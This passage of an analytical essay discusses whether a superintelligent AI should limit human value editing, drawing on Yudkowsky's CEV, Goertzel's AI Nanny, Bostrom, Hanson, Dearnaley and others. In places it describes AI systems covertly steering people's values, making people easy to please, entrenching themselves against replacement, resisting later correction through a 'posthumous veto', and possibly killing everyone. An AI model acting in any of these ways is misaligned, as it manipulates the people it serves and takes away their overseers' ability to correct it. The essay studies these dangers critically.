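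CEV also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four responses to changed values. It isn't a freeze, because Yudkowsky expected humanity's volition to change as people made more decisions, and he wanted their direct votes to take over once they were wise enough. He disliked giving wiser or kinder people more weight, which he thought came close to taking away other people's votes. But the AI would ask Fred which of his desires he wants counted, so Fred could discount his own hatred. This works well for desires that people wish they didn't have, but it does little about successful edits, because people will usually want their new desires to count.

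### Rules that he withdrew

Yudkowsky expected the paper to stay current until late June 2004, but according to a note in it, he had a new insight after two days. He had been confusing the process that the AI runs first with the kind of world that people might choose through it, which he called a Nice Place to Live. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged with the Nice Place to Live, and left the old passages in to show that he was still working things out.

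He worried that if the first process required compromise on everything, people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising, and might never escape the programmers' early mistakes. He wanted a strong enough win to be able to replace the process entirely. The rules might still have a place in it, but only if they didn't prevent that. The slowness to say yes, which would make a general ban on value editing hard to reach, is therefore his guess about what people would choose, and CEV doesn't guarantee it.

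He also guessed that people would choose background rules that worked like laws of nature and were few enough for anyone to learn. Ageing is a present-day example, though he would have liked to abolish it. If one of these rules barred obedience edits, they would fail to work, as perpetual-motion machines do. The AI wouldn't have to punish anybody, but nobody could break the rule in protest, which is how people have sometimes shown that a law was unjust.

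Under CEV, the extrapolation determines whether such a rule would exist. Yudkowsky wrote that CEV's purpose was to ask what solution people want. He was so wary of guesses about the answer that he made members of one mailing list donate to his institute before they could argue about it, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a permanent pass. Nobody can perform the extrapolation, so claims that CEV would permit or forbid value editing are predictions about its result.

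He didn't claim any moral authority for the result either, and said he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. So even if the calculation produced a ban, people could still ask what gave the AI the right to enforce it. Some philosophers think a ruler can get that right from what people would agree to under better conditions, but that claim needs its own argument.

### Why start with everybody?

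Yudkowsky knew that his plan might let a majority overrule a person's choices about herself. He considered an AI that would instead grant each individual's wishes separately, and thought this could be a good eventual arrangement but was a bad starting point. An AI that starts with humanity's combined volition can hand control to individuals if that volition favours it. He called starting with individual control a "one-way hatch", because nobody would have the power to change how the AI settles clashes between individuals or whom it counts as one, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

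Babies are his main example. A six-month-old doesn't want to become a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn it into a vastly intelligent infant, and its parents would have no say. He suggested that future humanity might define a range of acceptable mental states and require any mind outside that range to grow into it, as a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next.

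For children, this is close to Feinberg's right to an open future, but it would be much more troubling for adults. If the majority drew the range narrowly, the four might fall outside it and have to regrow their love of wilderness. Yudkowsky thought it was a separate question whether an older and wiser mind could choose to return to the psychology of a six-year-old, which would be an extreme value-changing self-modification. He left that question open.

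Both halves of the one-way argument are weaker than they sound. Individuals who control their own shares can form a collective if they all agree to join, but they can't force in anyone who refuses, which a libertarian would see as the main attraction. A collective can give up power, but nothing makes it do so. It could even block that change by restricting value edits, because a majority that kept everybody's values near its own would also keep people from coming to care more about individual freedom. Yudkowsky himself thought that the first generation might bind every later system to its choices, even if people changed their minds.

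His reasoning works better for some individual edits. An AI that forbids an edit this year can permit it next year, but a woman who has removed her ability to reconsider can't later decide to restore it. That is a good reason to make people wait before such edits. It doesn't support a permanent ban, and it gives little reason to delay an edit that the AI could easily undo.

### A critic, a bill of rights and an off switch

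Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that the plan made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky had admitted that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might disenfranchise the other 20% or make them grow into selfish people too. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people, since nothing else records them, and that if most of extrapolated humanity didn't recognize a right, that right might not prevail. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted it to have power over the minority themselves, not over him.

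This is a good answer, and it applies directly to value editing. Giving the woman who hates her envy a right to remove it gives her no power over her neighbours' minds. Yudkowsky replied that building this right into the AI would mean choosing libertarianism on behalf of all humanity, and he asked Rovner not to impose even that. But starting with a collective also means choosing for all humanity, and elsewhere in the paper he says that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a process that allows coercion, but he wasn't sure enough that it is correct.

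He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI for the same reason. He expected that at least three of any ten rights he listed would be wrong. He also imagined al-Qaeda's programmers building the AI. He would want them to leave out their own morality and consult everybody, so he thought he should do the same. By the same test, a transhumanist who wanted to include a right to edit one's values would have to consider a rival team just as certain that people have a duty to keep their faith.

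The test is fair for detailed moral codes, but it may rule out too much. Yudkowsky predicted that later generations would write their own bill of rights, and that for each right in it, most people would say he should never have put that right to a vote. If he could foresee that about rights in general, he might have protected at least the few he was surest of. His design let the extrapolated majority replace the rules, so he could have made those protections provisional, although he had objected to complicating the first process with guesses.

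Instead of rights, Yudkowsky proposed a Last Judge, if the theory turned out to need one. This tolerant, broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome before anything irreversible happened and approve or reject it. The programmers could switch the AI off at that stage but could not steer it. They could try again with a different starting process, perhaps three times in all, because a team that kept trying until it liked the outcome would in effect be choosing the outcome itself.

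A Last Judge might stop a future in which guards march everyone into clinics to have their values changed, but would judge gentler changes poorly. Yudkowsky says that something about any good future will horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. The judge's values would predate the clinics, so a world of happy people who had edited away jealousy might look monstrous to the judge. The judge could also only approve or reject a whole future, and so couldn't remove a bad rule about self-modification from an otherwise excellent one.

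Arbital, which presents CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence, adds a more elaborate check. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, and then the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors approves or rejects the result. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person that would not care about others' wishes or welfare if given unchecked power. If it rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down.

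The second attempt is a form of discounting, but it avoids the unfairness of penalizing people merely for having edited themselves. A man who was always callous loses as much influence as one who made himself callous. The four would lose none, because they are indifferent to wilderness, not to other people.

Value editing could cause more trouble if the AI settled disagreements by bargaining. Suppose the AI makes a random person dictator when talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to people who sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and one of them as dictator would give everyone else a future worth −100, while any other dictator would give them a future worth 1. The average value to everyone else of letting talks fail is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be slightly better off accepting a future worth 0, so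 the 1% can demand everything.

A person who only pretended to want to hurt others might fail to fool a superintelligence. If she could edit her own values, she could make the wish real and win concessions in the bargaining. An AI could forbid that edit as a threat to others, but Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point as reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. Changing the starting point is the better remedy because it also deals with people who were already cruel.

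### Powers that come too early

By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned against something very like the Sysop. That December he posted "Devil's Offers", an essay that discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which AIs will edit anyone's mind on request and the law allows any peaceful activity. A father warns his son that an adult can delete his own free will in one rash moment, and that nobody may then restore it against his wishes. According to the summary that MinibearRex (2013) reposted, a single failure of resolve in an entire life can lead to permanent addiction or a bad edit of one's brain. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once thought a kind superintelligence should go around offering people options and doing as they asked.

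He now distinguished between an AI forbidding people to use a power they have become able to acquire for themselves, to protect them from themselves, and an AI declining to give them the power before they are ready. He thought the second was much easier to justify, and that letting people sell such powers to one another fell somewhere in between. People who wanted to edit their brains could learn enough neuroscience to do it. For the most dangerous edits, they might have to make the discoveries themselves, and he suggested that a singleton (Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order) might be justified in banning certain standard textbooks. He compared such obstacles to gravity, which stops people from floating off into space but is not a form of tyranny.

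The distinction between refusing to help and prohibiting has some force. Sandberg's right to morphological freedom is a right against interference, so an AI that merely declined to perform a modification would not violate it. But a ban on textbooks interferes with everyone who wants to write or read them. If the AI also stops clinics from sharing what they know, its refusal to help becomes very hard to distinguish from prohibition. Mill objected to rules that would make poison almost impossible to get, and he would probably have objected to these restrictions too. They also differ from natural limits such as gravity because someone designed them to restrict what people can do.

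One commenter on the essay also doubted that being able to recreate a power from scratch was much evidence that a person would use it well. Another pointed out that people who can't read about others' mistakes will have to make their own. A third noted that knowing how to change a brain is different from knowing how to repair one. The rule also favours people who are good at science. A neuroscientist could edit himself on a whim, while a woman who was bad at chemistry would be stuck with her envy, however carefully she had thought about removing it.

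Several commenters preferred to make rash edits harder. One would have required ten hours of continuous, unwavering choice. Another proposed automatic reversal, modelled on Windows XP, which restored the old screen resolution a few seconds after a change in case the user could no longer see the screen. Yudkowsky worried that people who thought they could always go back would be more willing to ignore a warning.

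The screen is an imperfect model because the user can keep the new setting by confirming it, and someone with new values would probably confirm them. A value edit would have to be reversed whatever the person said at the time. She could spend a month with her new values, return to her old ones with her memories intact, and then decide whether to make the edit permanent.

This would help the woman who is tired of her envy, and it is far less restrictive than a ban. It would help the guru's follower even more, since she could look back on a month of obedience with her judgment restored. The main drawback is that it ends the trial against the wishes of the person she has become. Most people would probably accept that for a month-long trial if she had agreed to it beforehand, but they might not if the trial lasted thirty years.

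### Help that leaves people nothing to do

Yudkowsky's companion essay *Free to Optimize* is about a subtler way to lose control of one's life. It begins with judges who follow precedent. He had thought they did this only out of respect for the past, until he learned the usual justification, which is that people can plan only if they know what the courts will do, and a court that aimed at the best result in every case would be hard to predict.

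An AI that aims at the best result in every life might be worse. Suppose it aims for a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, gives him the missing $250 and does nothing else. He would have ended up with a million however hard he was inclined to work, because the AI would have given him the full amount if it had expected him to earn nothing. An AI that gave everyone a flat million would help him far more and control him less. He would finish with $1,999,750, and every dollar he earned would add to his total.

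In the same way, an AI could control people's values without forbidding anything. It might predict which of the ten will want to lose their love of wilderness, and arrange for each to meet a charming forester the week before they would have called the clinic. Nobody would go to the clinic, even though it stayed open. A published ban would leave these people freer in one respect, because they would know about it and could argue against it or plan around it.

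Yudkowsky's suggested remedy is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and no meddling beyond that. This counts against having the AI review every edit on its merits, even though such review would be more accurate than any general rule. If the rule were that all edits must be reversible for a year, a woman could plan her life around it, which she couldn't do if each edit depended on a superintelligence's opinion of what is best for her.

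A commenter doubted that the rules people want could be simple enough to work without something intelligent to apply them. To apply a rule against permanent obedience, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a convert is obedient or merely devout. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict judges quite well because judges think in similar ways to them, but he agreed that a mind smarter than any human would be less predictable. For value editing, this favours rules that people can check for themselves, such as a waiting period, over rules that depend on how the AI judges someone's character.

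### A temporary nanny

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, proposed in 2011 that humanity should put off the problem. He thought that something like the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, was probably close and that nobody could tell how it would turn out. He suggested that a powerful but limited AI, which he called an "AI Nanny", could keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he gives the AI mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and considers both a temporary version and one that would prevent a Singularity for ever.

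The wiki article *Nanny AI* describes a proposal that is mainly about dangerous machines, but it lists features that would matter for self-modification too. The system would block any technology that might hinder it, which could include self-modifications that made people clever enough to outwit it. People could prompt it to reinterpret its goals, and it would hand over control to another AI at a predetermined time.

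A temporary ban on value editing is easier to defend than a permanent one. If it is meant to stop people from making irreversible changes before anyone understands them, it need not imply that adults are unfit to run their own lives. A fixed end date also protects people whose values the ban has shaped, because the ban would lapse even if they grew so used to unedited minds that they would never vote to lift it. The AI would have to be unable to postpone that date, since a system that blocks every technology able to hinder it could otherwise stay in power indefinitely.

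Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, people would have to nearly finish that work before they could build the system meant to give them time for it. Whether the nanny stepped down as planned would also depend on its makers' skill. And because it would hand control to another AI, people waiting to modify themselves would then depend on what that AI allowed.

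## The case for limiting change: competition and drift, 2004 to 2026

A temporary ban on value editing can be justified by the time it gives people to think. Justifying a permanent limit requires a danger that more thinking won't remove, and to avoid paternalism, that danger has to be something other than people choosing badly for themselves. Competition might be such a danger. Even if everyone chose their edits freely and liked the results, the edits that spread furthest might produce a world that hardly anyone would have chosen.

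### Edits that spread because they pay

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen once people can copy their minds onto computers. In the first, these copies, called uploads, start renting skills they used to have. One stops doing arithmetic because she can buy it by the hour, and another rents a language module to put his thoughts into words. Some eventually let a rented module make their decisions too. Those who prefer to think for themselves gradually lose out because doing so is less efficient. The result could be a rich economy of extremely clever systems in which nobody is conscious.

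In the second story, people stay conscious but give up whatever doesn't help them compete. A taste for love, games, jokes and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children. But the most successful type of upload might do drab, repetitive work without a break.

Neither story requires force or deception. A man who edits away his wish for free weekends may be content, and an AI that stopped him for his own good would be a hard paternalist. The worry is what happens to everyone else, and to the distant future, when people like him multiply faster than those who keep that wish.

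Present conditions are a poor guide to how fast populations could grow, because most people don't try to have as many descendants as they can. Groups that come closer to doing so grow quickly. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, with an average of nine children per woman. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. Their numbers might double within days, far faster than any economy could grow, so average incomes would fall towards subsistence.

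Bostrom thinks it possible but doubtful that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. They could also have an auditor confirm their talents, much as a bank checks an applicant's financial statements rather than relying on a Rolex as a sign of wealth. A display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying their own wealth.

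He says there is no strong reason to think either that evolution will go this way by default or that it won't. So his case for controlling evolution is conditional, but the loss would be so large that even a modest chance of it deserves attention.

### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Suppose 1% of people make an edit that lets their type grow 5% faster per period than everyone else. At the start there are 99 unedited people for each edited one. That ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.05 each period, so the two types are equal in number when 1.05 to the power *t* is 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 periods. After another 94, edited people make up 99% of the population. Reaching half takes about 2,350 years if a period is a human generation of 25 years, or about three months if it is one day in the life of an upload.

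A ban would reduce the number of people who start with the advantage, but even if only one person in a billion evades the ban, the evaders' type reaches half the population in about 425 periods. To prevent this, the ban has to be almost perfect and last as long as the advantage does.

Bostrom considers prevention a "non-starter" for a related reason. Some people alive today would make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. New variants would keep appearing through learning, growth and unexpected combinations of enhancements. Stopping all of them might require a static society that forbade individual experiments and social reorganisation, which he thinks would be bad in itself. He would allow narrower prevention where the harm is clear and specific and prevention would sacrifice little,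 such as a law against building powerful AIs that are hostile to human values.

His main proposal is to change economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep the capacities people value. In the example, taking about 4.8% of the edited type's wealth each period would cancel its advantage and hold the shares at 1% and 99%, if each type's numbers follow its wealth and the AI spends the money in ways that help both types equally. If the AI gives the money to unedited people instead, a lower rate is enough, such as 2.4% once the two types are equal in size. But the tax has to cancel the whole advantage, because removing half of it would only lengthen the wait from 94 periods to 186.

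With such a tax, the AI could leave the edit legal. People who wanted to lose their taste for free weekends for its own sake could still do so and end up about as well off as their neighbours, but those who wanted only to get ahead would have no reason to. This is close to Gerald Dworkin's forty-hour week. Mill distrusted taxes meant purely to discourage drinking and might have distrusted this one too, but it removes an advantage over other people without making the edit itself hard to get.

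Choosing what to tax is harder. If the AI taxes people whose lives it considers empty, it has to judge which lives are worthwhile, and liberals who believe in neutrality will object. It could instead tax any type that grows unusually fast, whatever its values. This tax would be more neutral, but it would also fall on an unedited family that saves a lot and has many children, and it would discourage useful inventions. The AI might reasonably exempt growth that leaves others as much room as before. It would then have to decide how much room each type is entitled to, which is a question about fair shares rather than whose values are best.

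### Why people can't simply protect what they value

Bostrom has three answers for a libertarian who might ask why a tax is needed when people who love music can keep spending their own money on it, however rich the edited become. First, the richer, edited people might rob the others, either openly or by lobbying for unfair laws. Second, some of the music lovers or their children might change their values, and the group would shrink unless at least as many people moved the other way. Third, the survival of people who enjoy life is a public good. Even if a million people want such people to exist in the distant future, each knows that her own contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends her money on something else.

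Even without theft, the faster type would reach unclaimed land, sunlight and planets first. The slower type could keep its original population forever and still own a shrinking fraction of everything. Yudkowsky's rule that anyone who creates a person must give that person enough matter to live on would slow the copying but wouldn't stop the faster type from accumulating wealth.

Competition also weakens the case for freezing the AI's target while leaving edits legal. If the edited type grows from 1% to 99% of the population, an AI with a frozen target would govern nearly everybody by the values of a tiny minority. Preventing the edit would avoid that, but so would a tax that kept each type's share of the population steady, and the tax would leave people in control of their own minds.

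A tax on fast growth has to apply everywhere, however. If one island taxes its fast growers and the next doesn't, the second island grows faster, and the same selection happens between islands. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforced itself. It could leave most people's lives alone, since it could step in later if an experiment went wrong. He admits that a singleton would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. His argument gives humanity a reason to coordinate, but it doesn't show that any particular AI has the right to direct that coordination.

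He suggests a gentler safeguard in a footnote. Before an edit, a person could give people she trusts the power to reverse it if it changes her in a way she wouldn't have approved of. An upload could appoint a copy of herself. This arrangement would suit someone who feared becoming the guru's follower by accident, because she would be choosing the restriction herself. It would do little about competition, since the people who most wanted to get ahead wouldn't agree to it.

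### Hanson's opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human cultures now face too little selection. He argues that the world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that those with harmful habits tended to shrink or die. Most have since merged into a few national cultures and then into something close to a single world culture. Wealth and peace protect this culture from the effects of harmful habits, while activists keep changing its norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and fears that it could end in collapse.

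In *the end of culture*, his preferred cure is to steer culture deliberately towards adaptation. People would have to learn to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. They would also need more competent governments and have to care more about whether their groups survive and grow. Markets could estimate the future success of small groups, whose leaders would lose their jobs if the estimates fell. Because few people care about such success directly, he suggests large groups could aim for something a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space. Alternatively, capitalism could run everything, including fertility and government, though he concedes that most people hate this idea.

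He has more hope for AIs. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* proposes that competition for profit could keep AI cultures adaptive, as long as people don't protect AIs from the market out of love or tie them by law to human culture out of fear. One reader asked why anybody would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

That reader's question is close to Bostrom's. He points out that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have been fitter than they were, but its victory wouldn't be good. Even if an AI can predict from a value's adaptiveness that it will last, it can't conclude that the value deserves to. Hanson still has a point that a culture can't promote anything once it has died out, so anyone who loves music has a reason to care whether music lovers have successors. A tax that makes a valued way of life competitive would partly satisfy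 both men.

A ban on value editing would satisfy neither. It would keep humanity's values alike, removing the variety Hanson thinks a healthy culture needs. If those shared values included a mistake that did its harm slowly, no rival group would be free of it and doing better. Editing would produce more variety, but Hanson would then want harsh competition among the results, which could destroy love and play.

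*Staying Like Foragers* describes the wish to protect shared human values from competition as an attitude that suits foragers and that wealth, health and peace now let people indulge. This may well be where the wish comes from, but its age is no reason to give it up, just as age is no reason to give up a taste for music, which might be equally old.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in a 2025 book that people can learn very little from a powerful AI's training about what it will eventually want, so it will probably want something strange and kill everyone to get it. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the same argument would apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed, so people who fear AI should fear their own descendants just as much. He takes this implication as a reason to doubt the argument. He thinks that joy is probably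 common among minds, that people can predict something from past training, and that they may have a long time to react to behaviour they dislike.

Someone who found the original argument convincing could draw the opposite conclusion and try to restrict changes in humans too. The two cases differ somewhat, because a woman who edits out her envy keeps almost all of her human mind, and her neighbours can therefore predict her much better than they could predict a newly trained machine. The cases become more alike as edits accumulate over many generations.

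### A weather vane on a moving car

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, worries about value changes that happen even without competition. In 2023 he considered an AI whose ultimate goal is to learn what humans value and bring it about. Such an AI has a strong reason to keep that goal, but what it does can still change as people's wants change, just as someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashions keeps replacing her clothes. Dearnaley later compared this to steering a self-driving car by a weather vane on its own bonnet.

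An AI could exploit this by making people easy to please, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. But Dearnaley thinks an AI with no such plan still poses a problem, because whatever it does will affect schools, jobs, entertainment and medicine, all of which shape values. Human biology puts some limit on how far values can change, but gene editing and brain implants would remove most of that limit.

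Each step might look good to the people taking it, just as the woman with rising ideals of empathy approved of every increase. After enough steps, the people at the start might understand their descendants' values perfectly and find nothing in them worth having. Values may also have no tendency to return, because they can vary in so many ways that random changes are likely to keep taking them further away. Dearnaley put the chance of something like this at roughly 50%.

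A commenter objected that an aligned AI would see the problem and wouldn't just do whatever people currently said they wanted. Dearnaley replied that he had never imagined an AI that took people at their word. Even one that studied them deeply would be studying people of its own time, and it isn't clear why it should prefer the views of the generation that happened to build it.

### Looking for an anchor

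He considered several ways to keep the target fixed. The AI could try to follow the values people would have if it didn't influence them, but no such people would exist for it to study. There is also no natural upbringing that reveals people's true values. The nearest thing might be life in a band of hunter-gatherers, and those bands differed greatly from one another. The AI could look up the values people held just before superintelligence and use those, but those people would have had only naive opinions about uploading or merging with machines. Averaging values over a long period would slow the change but not stop it. Coherent extrapolated volition would require the AI to predict the growth of a civilisation that contained AIs as clever as itself, and he doubted that any AI could do this.

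The AI could also count distance from today's values against a change, so that large changes would need large benefits. Dearnaley disliked giving his own generation that much power, since it still has plenty of racism and sexism. Counting the values of everyone who has ever lived would be less presumptuous, as only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now. But most of the dead lived before modern science, and many held views that he considers worse.

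His most elaborate anchor uses imaginary histories. The AI would start from the world just before superintelligence, make many small random changes, and predict how each version would develop. It would discard the versions that ended in disaster and ask the societies in the rest to judge one another. Each society would probably rank itself first, but those votes would cancel out, and the values that the others found most acceptable would win. However, if every imaginary society used this method, they would all drift towards each other's opinions and stop being independent judges.

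Two examples helped Dearnaley decide what to do. In the first, he supposed that psychopathy is mainly genetic, that 2% to 4% of people have it, and that doctors can edit the genes responsible in infants. Most people fear psychopaths, so an AI following the majority would probably phase the condition out over a few generations. Humanity's combined values would then change permanently, because a minority with very different values would be gone. He thought he would agree with this, though it made him uneasy.

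The second concerns war, where people find killing easier once they stop seeing the enemy as human. If everyone edited away the ability to dehumanise, the first group to restore it would have an advantage in any war. Dearnaley suggests a different edit that would let people dehumanise only those who had clearly done it to someone first. Hardly anyone with this edit would ever start dehumanising others, and they could still defend themselves against a group without it.

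### Votes for the Stone Age

Under his tentative proposal, evolved-values learning, the AI would count an engineered change in values only if people with the new genes, using Stone Age tools in some natural habitat, could do at least as well as their ancestors. The war edit would count, because edited tribes would hold their own against unedited ones. Removing psychopathy would not, because psychopaths could reappear and prosper among people who had no defence against them. The AI would therefore have to keep counting what the missing psychopaths, 2% to 4% of people, would have wanted, unless everyone else also became much better at spotting and shunning psychopaths. Changes from implants would almost never count.

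In this form of discounting, the AI counts what the edited person would have wanted without the edit, rather than ignoring her. In the territory of ten, a hunter-gatherer with no interest in wild land would presumably do badly, so the AI treats the four edited people as if they still wanted 50. If two of the other six then hear a good argument and come to want 80, the average is 56. It would be 60 if the AI left the four out and 50 if it froze the target. The average would be higher than 56 if the AI judged that the same argument would have persuaded some of the four.

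A large advantage of Dearnaley's rule is that an AI gains nothing by editing people to be easily satisfied, because it must still serve the values they would have had without the editing. The rule also allows the values the AI serves to change within limits, as the war example shows.

One of Dearnaley's reasons for letting success in the Stone Age decide whose values count is insurance. If civilisation collapsed, the survivors might have to hunt and gather again, and people with the wrong edits would die out. That is a good reason to make sure that some people keep the necessary abilities, but it has little to do with whose wishes deserve weight today. Unedited people who couldn't survive as hunter-gatherers still get a full say. Dearnaley also accepts that edits which wore off without a monthly pill might deal with the danger.

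His other reason is that evolved values reflect what a creature needs to survive and reproduce, while a designer could have chosen any values. But evolution selected for traits that spread genes, and nobody thinks all such traits are good. One of them is the readiness to dehumanise enemies, which he wants to change.

The rule also gives strange answers about particular people. If a woman edited herself to care more about strangers, the AI would ignore her new concern because it might make her do worse in a world of small, hostile bands, but it would respect an edit to care only about her relatives, which might help her there. If envy once helped people insist on their share of the meat, the AI would keep providing for a woman's envy even after she had removed it. And if someone came to care about strangers by reading novels, the AI would count that concern in full, because the test applies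 to engineered changes and not to ordinary persuasion.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The AI could give no weight to changes it had caused or encouraged, and full weight to changes people made for their own reasons, as the woman who hates her envy would. Dearnaley would say that the two can't be separated, and in many cases he would be right. A man who visits a clinic after years of living with AI tutors and AI friends can't say how much of the idea was his. But courts deal with undue influence without tracing every cause of a decision, and an AI could at least be barred from advertising edits or steering people towards them.

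### How long a mistake could last

Dearnaley thinks an anchor would have to be part of the AI's ultimate goal, because later generations would otherwise remove it. The AI would then resist their attempts to change it, which he calls a "posthumous veto". This made him hesitate over the anchor, and he said the choice seemed to depend on whether a person likes or fears novelty.

Such a veto could last an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past rulers couldn't do this because they died, their successors wanted other things, and written instructions didn't cover new situations. An institution run by AIs could store whole minds that understood its founders' aims and consult them when new questions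 arose. If an AI drifted, the institution could restore an earlier version of it, and it could keep copies in many places in case of disaster. If most of the world's powers gave the institution enough strength to defend itself, hardly anything on Earth could remove it.

Copying is a large part of how an AI could keep its values from drifting. Suppose it stores three copies of them, repairs the copies regularly by majority vote, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted between repairs. If the faults are independent, the chance that two or more copies are corrupted before the next repair is only about three in a million, and extra copies make it smaller. But this protects only against later damage. If the original contains a moral mistake, every copy will contain it too, and the repairs will restore it if one copy loses it.

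An AI that had kept Europe's prevailing values from changing after 1700 would probably have protected slavery and the rule of kings. Today's values may contain errors just as serious, perhaps about animals or digital minds, and the people who hold them would struggle to notice. Our approval of the changes since 1700 proves little by itself, because every generation tends to approve of its own values. A better reason to think the change was an improvement is that false beliefs supported slavery, such as the claim that enslaved people couldn't reason or govern themselves. A person from 1700 could have recognised those beliefs as errors once she had the evidence.

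### If free people never agree

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people's values would converge on the right answer, even with plenty of time, information and freedom to reflect. Some people hope for this convergence because edits along the way would then do no lasting harm, and no restriction would be needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of today's agreement exists because people with different ultimate aims need the same things for now, such as health, peace and wealth. Once technology supplies those, the differences matter more. People might learn moral facts, if there are any, and still not care enough to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargains between groups that want different things.

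An AI that restricts editing to keep human values coherent faces a problem whether or not free reflection makes those values converge. If it does, the AI can wait, and needs to stop only edits that would destroy a person's ability to reflect. If it doesn't, the AI would have to create coherence rather than protect humanity's progress towards it.

Coherent values can also be wrong. Suppose the animals in the territory will die out unless 60% of it stays wild. All ten people care about the animals, but none of them knows about the 60% threshold. Each wants 50% to stay wild, so they agree completely and the animals die out. If some of them edited themselves to love wilderness more and then wanted 70% or 80%, the group would agree less. But those people would have a reason to ask whether 50% was enough, and what they found out might persuade the others.

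Drift is no more reliable. A random edit is as likely to produce someone who wants 20 as someone who wants 80, and competition might favour whoever builds the most factories. People are better able to find their mistakes when they have a supply of different views and the ability to compare them and change course. An edit that makes someone permanently obedient removes a little of that ability, and a type of person that crowds out all others could remove nearly all of it. An AI that banned every value-changing edit would protect the ability to compare views but cut off much of the supply.

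## The moral enhancement dispute and its evidence, 2008 to 2026

One person with an engineered virus could kill millions within months, whereas competition might take many generations to replace humanity's values. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that the danger of such attacks gives society a reason to change people's values deliberately.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), John Harris, a critic of Persson and Savulescu, quotes their argument in five steps. Harming people is easier than helping them. Science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, is putting the power to kill millions within reach of small groups and individuals. In a large population, somebody will want to use that power unless moral enhancement becomes extremely widespread. Nobody can yet morally enhance people on that scale. Until that becomes possible, cognitive enhancement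 makes the world more dangerous in at least one respect. Persson and Savulescu concluded that any safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it.

Suppose 1,000 people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries that year is about 10%. If better tools and cleverer people raise the number with the means to 10,000, the chance rises to 63%. A treatment that halved everyone's willingness to try would lower it only to 39%. To get back to 10%, the treatment would have to make each person ten times less likely to try. This arithmetic supports the worry about cognitive enhancement, but it also supports Harris's point that merely reducing malevolence can't eliminate a risk that one malevolent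 person is enough to create.

Harris also denied that harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and said it is almost never possible to save that many lives as quickly. Harris answered with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. Vaccines save far more people. These examples refute the claim as stated, but they don't show that defence will keep up with attack, because a society with thousands of possible attackers has to stop every one of them.

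His better point is that asteroids, new diseases and careless scientists may be just as dangerous as wicked people. Cognitive enhancement might help with all of these, so postponing it would also lead to deaths. A superintelligence strengthens this reply, since it could develop vaccines and guard laboratories without changing anyone's character.

If it couldn't do those things well enough, the argument would support more than a ban on dangerous edits. A man who is indifferent to strangers is equally dangerous whether he was born that way or paid a clinic to make him so. An AI that forbids the edit because such people are too dangerous has the same reason to treat the man who was born indifferent. To leave him untreated, it would need a further principle, such as that forcing an operation on someone is worse than refusing one. So this argument can't justify keeping humanity's values as they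 are. It would forbid some edits and require others, and it gives no reason to refuse the four people who want to stop caring about wilderness.

### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer that reads everyone's mind and can alter a thought within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to do something like murder, torture or rape, and makes the person change their mind or forget the idea. It does not intervene to stop petty theft, because its makers consider interference with freedom bad in itself and think only preventing a greater evil can justify it.

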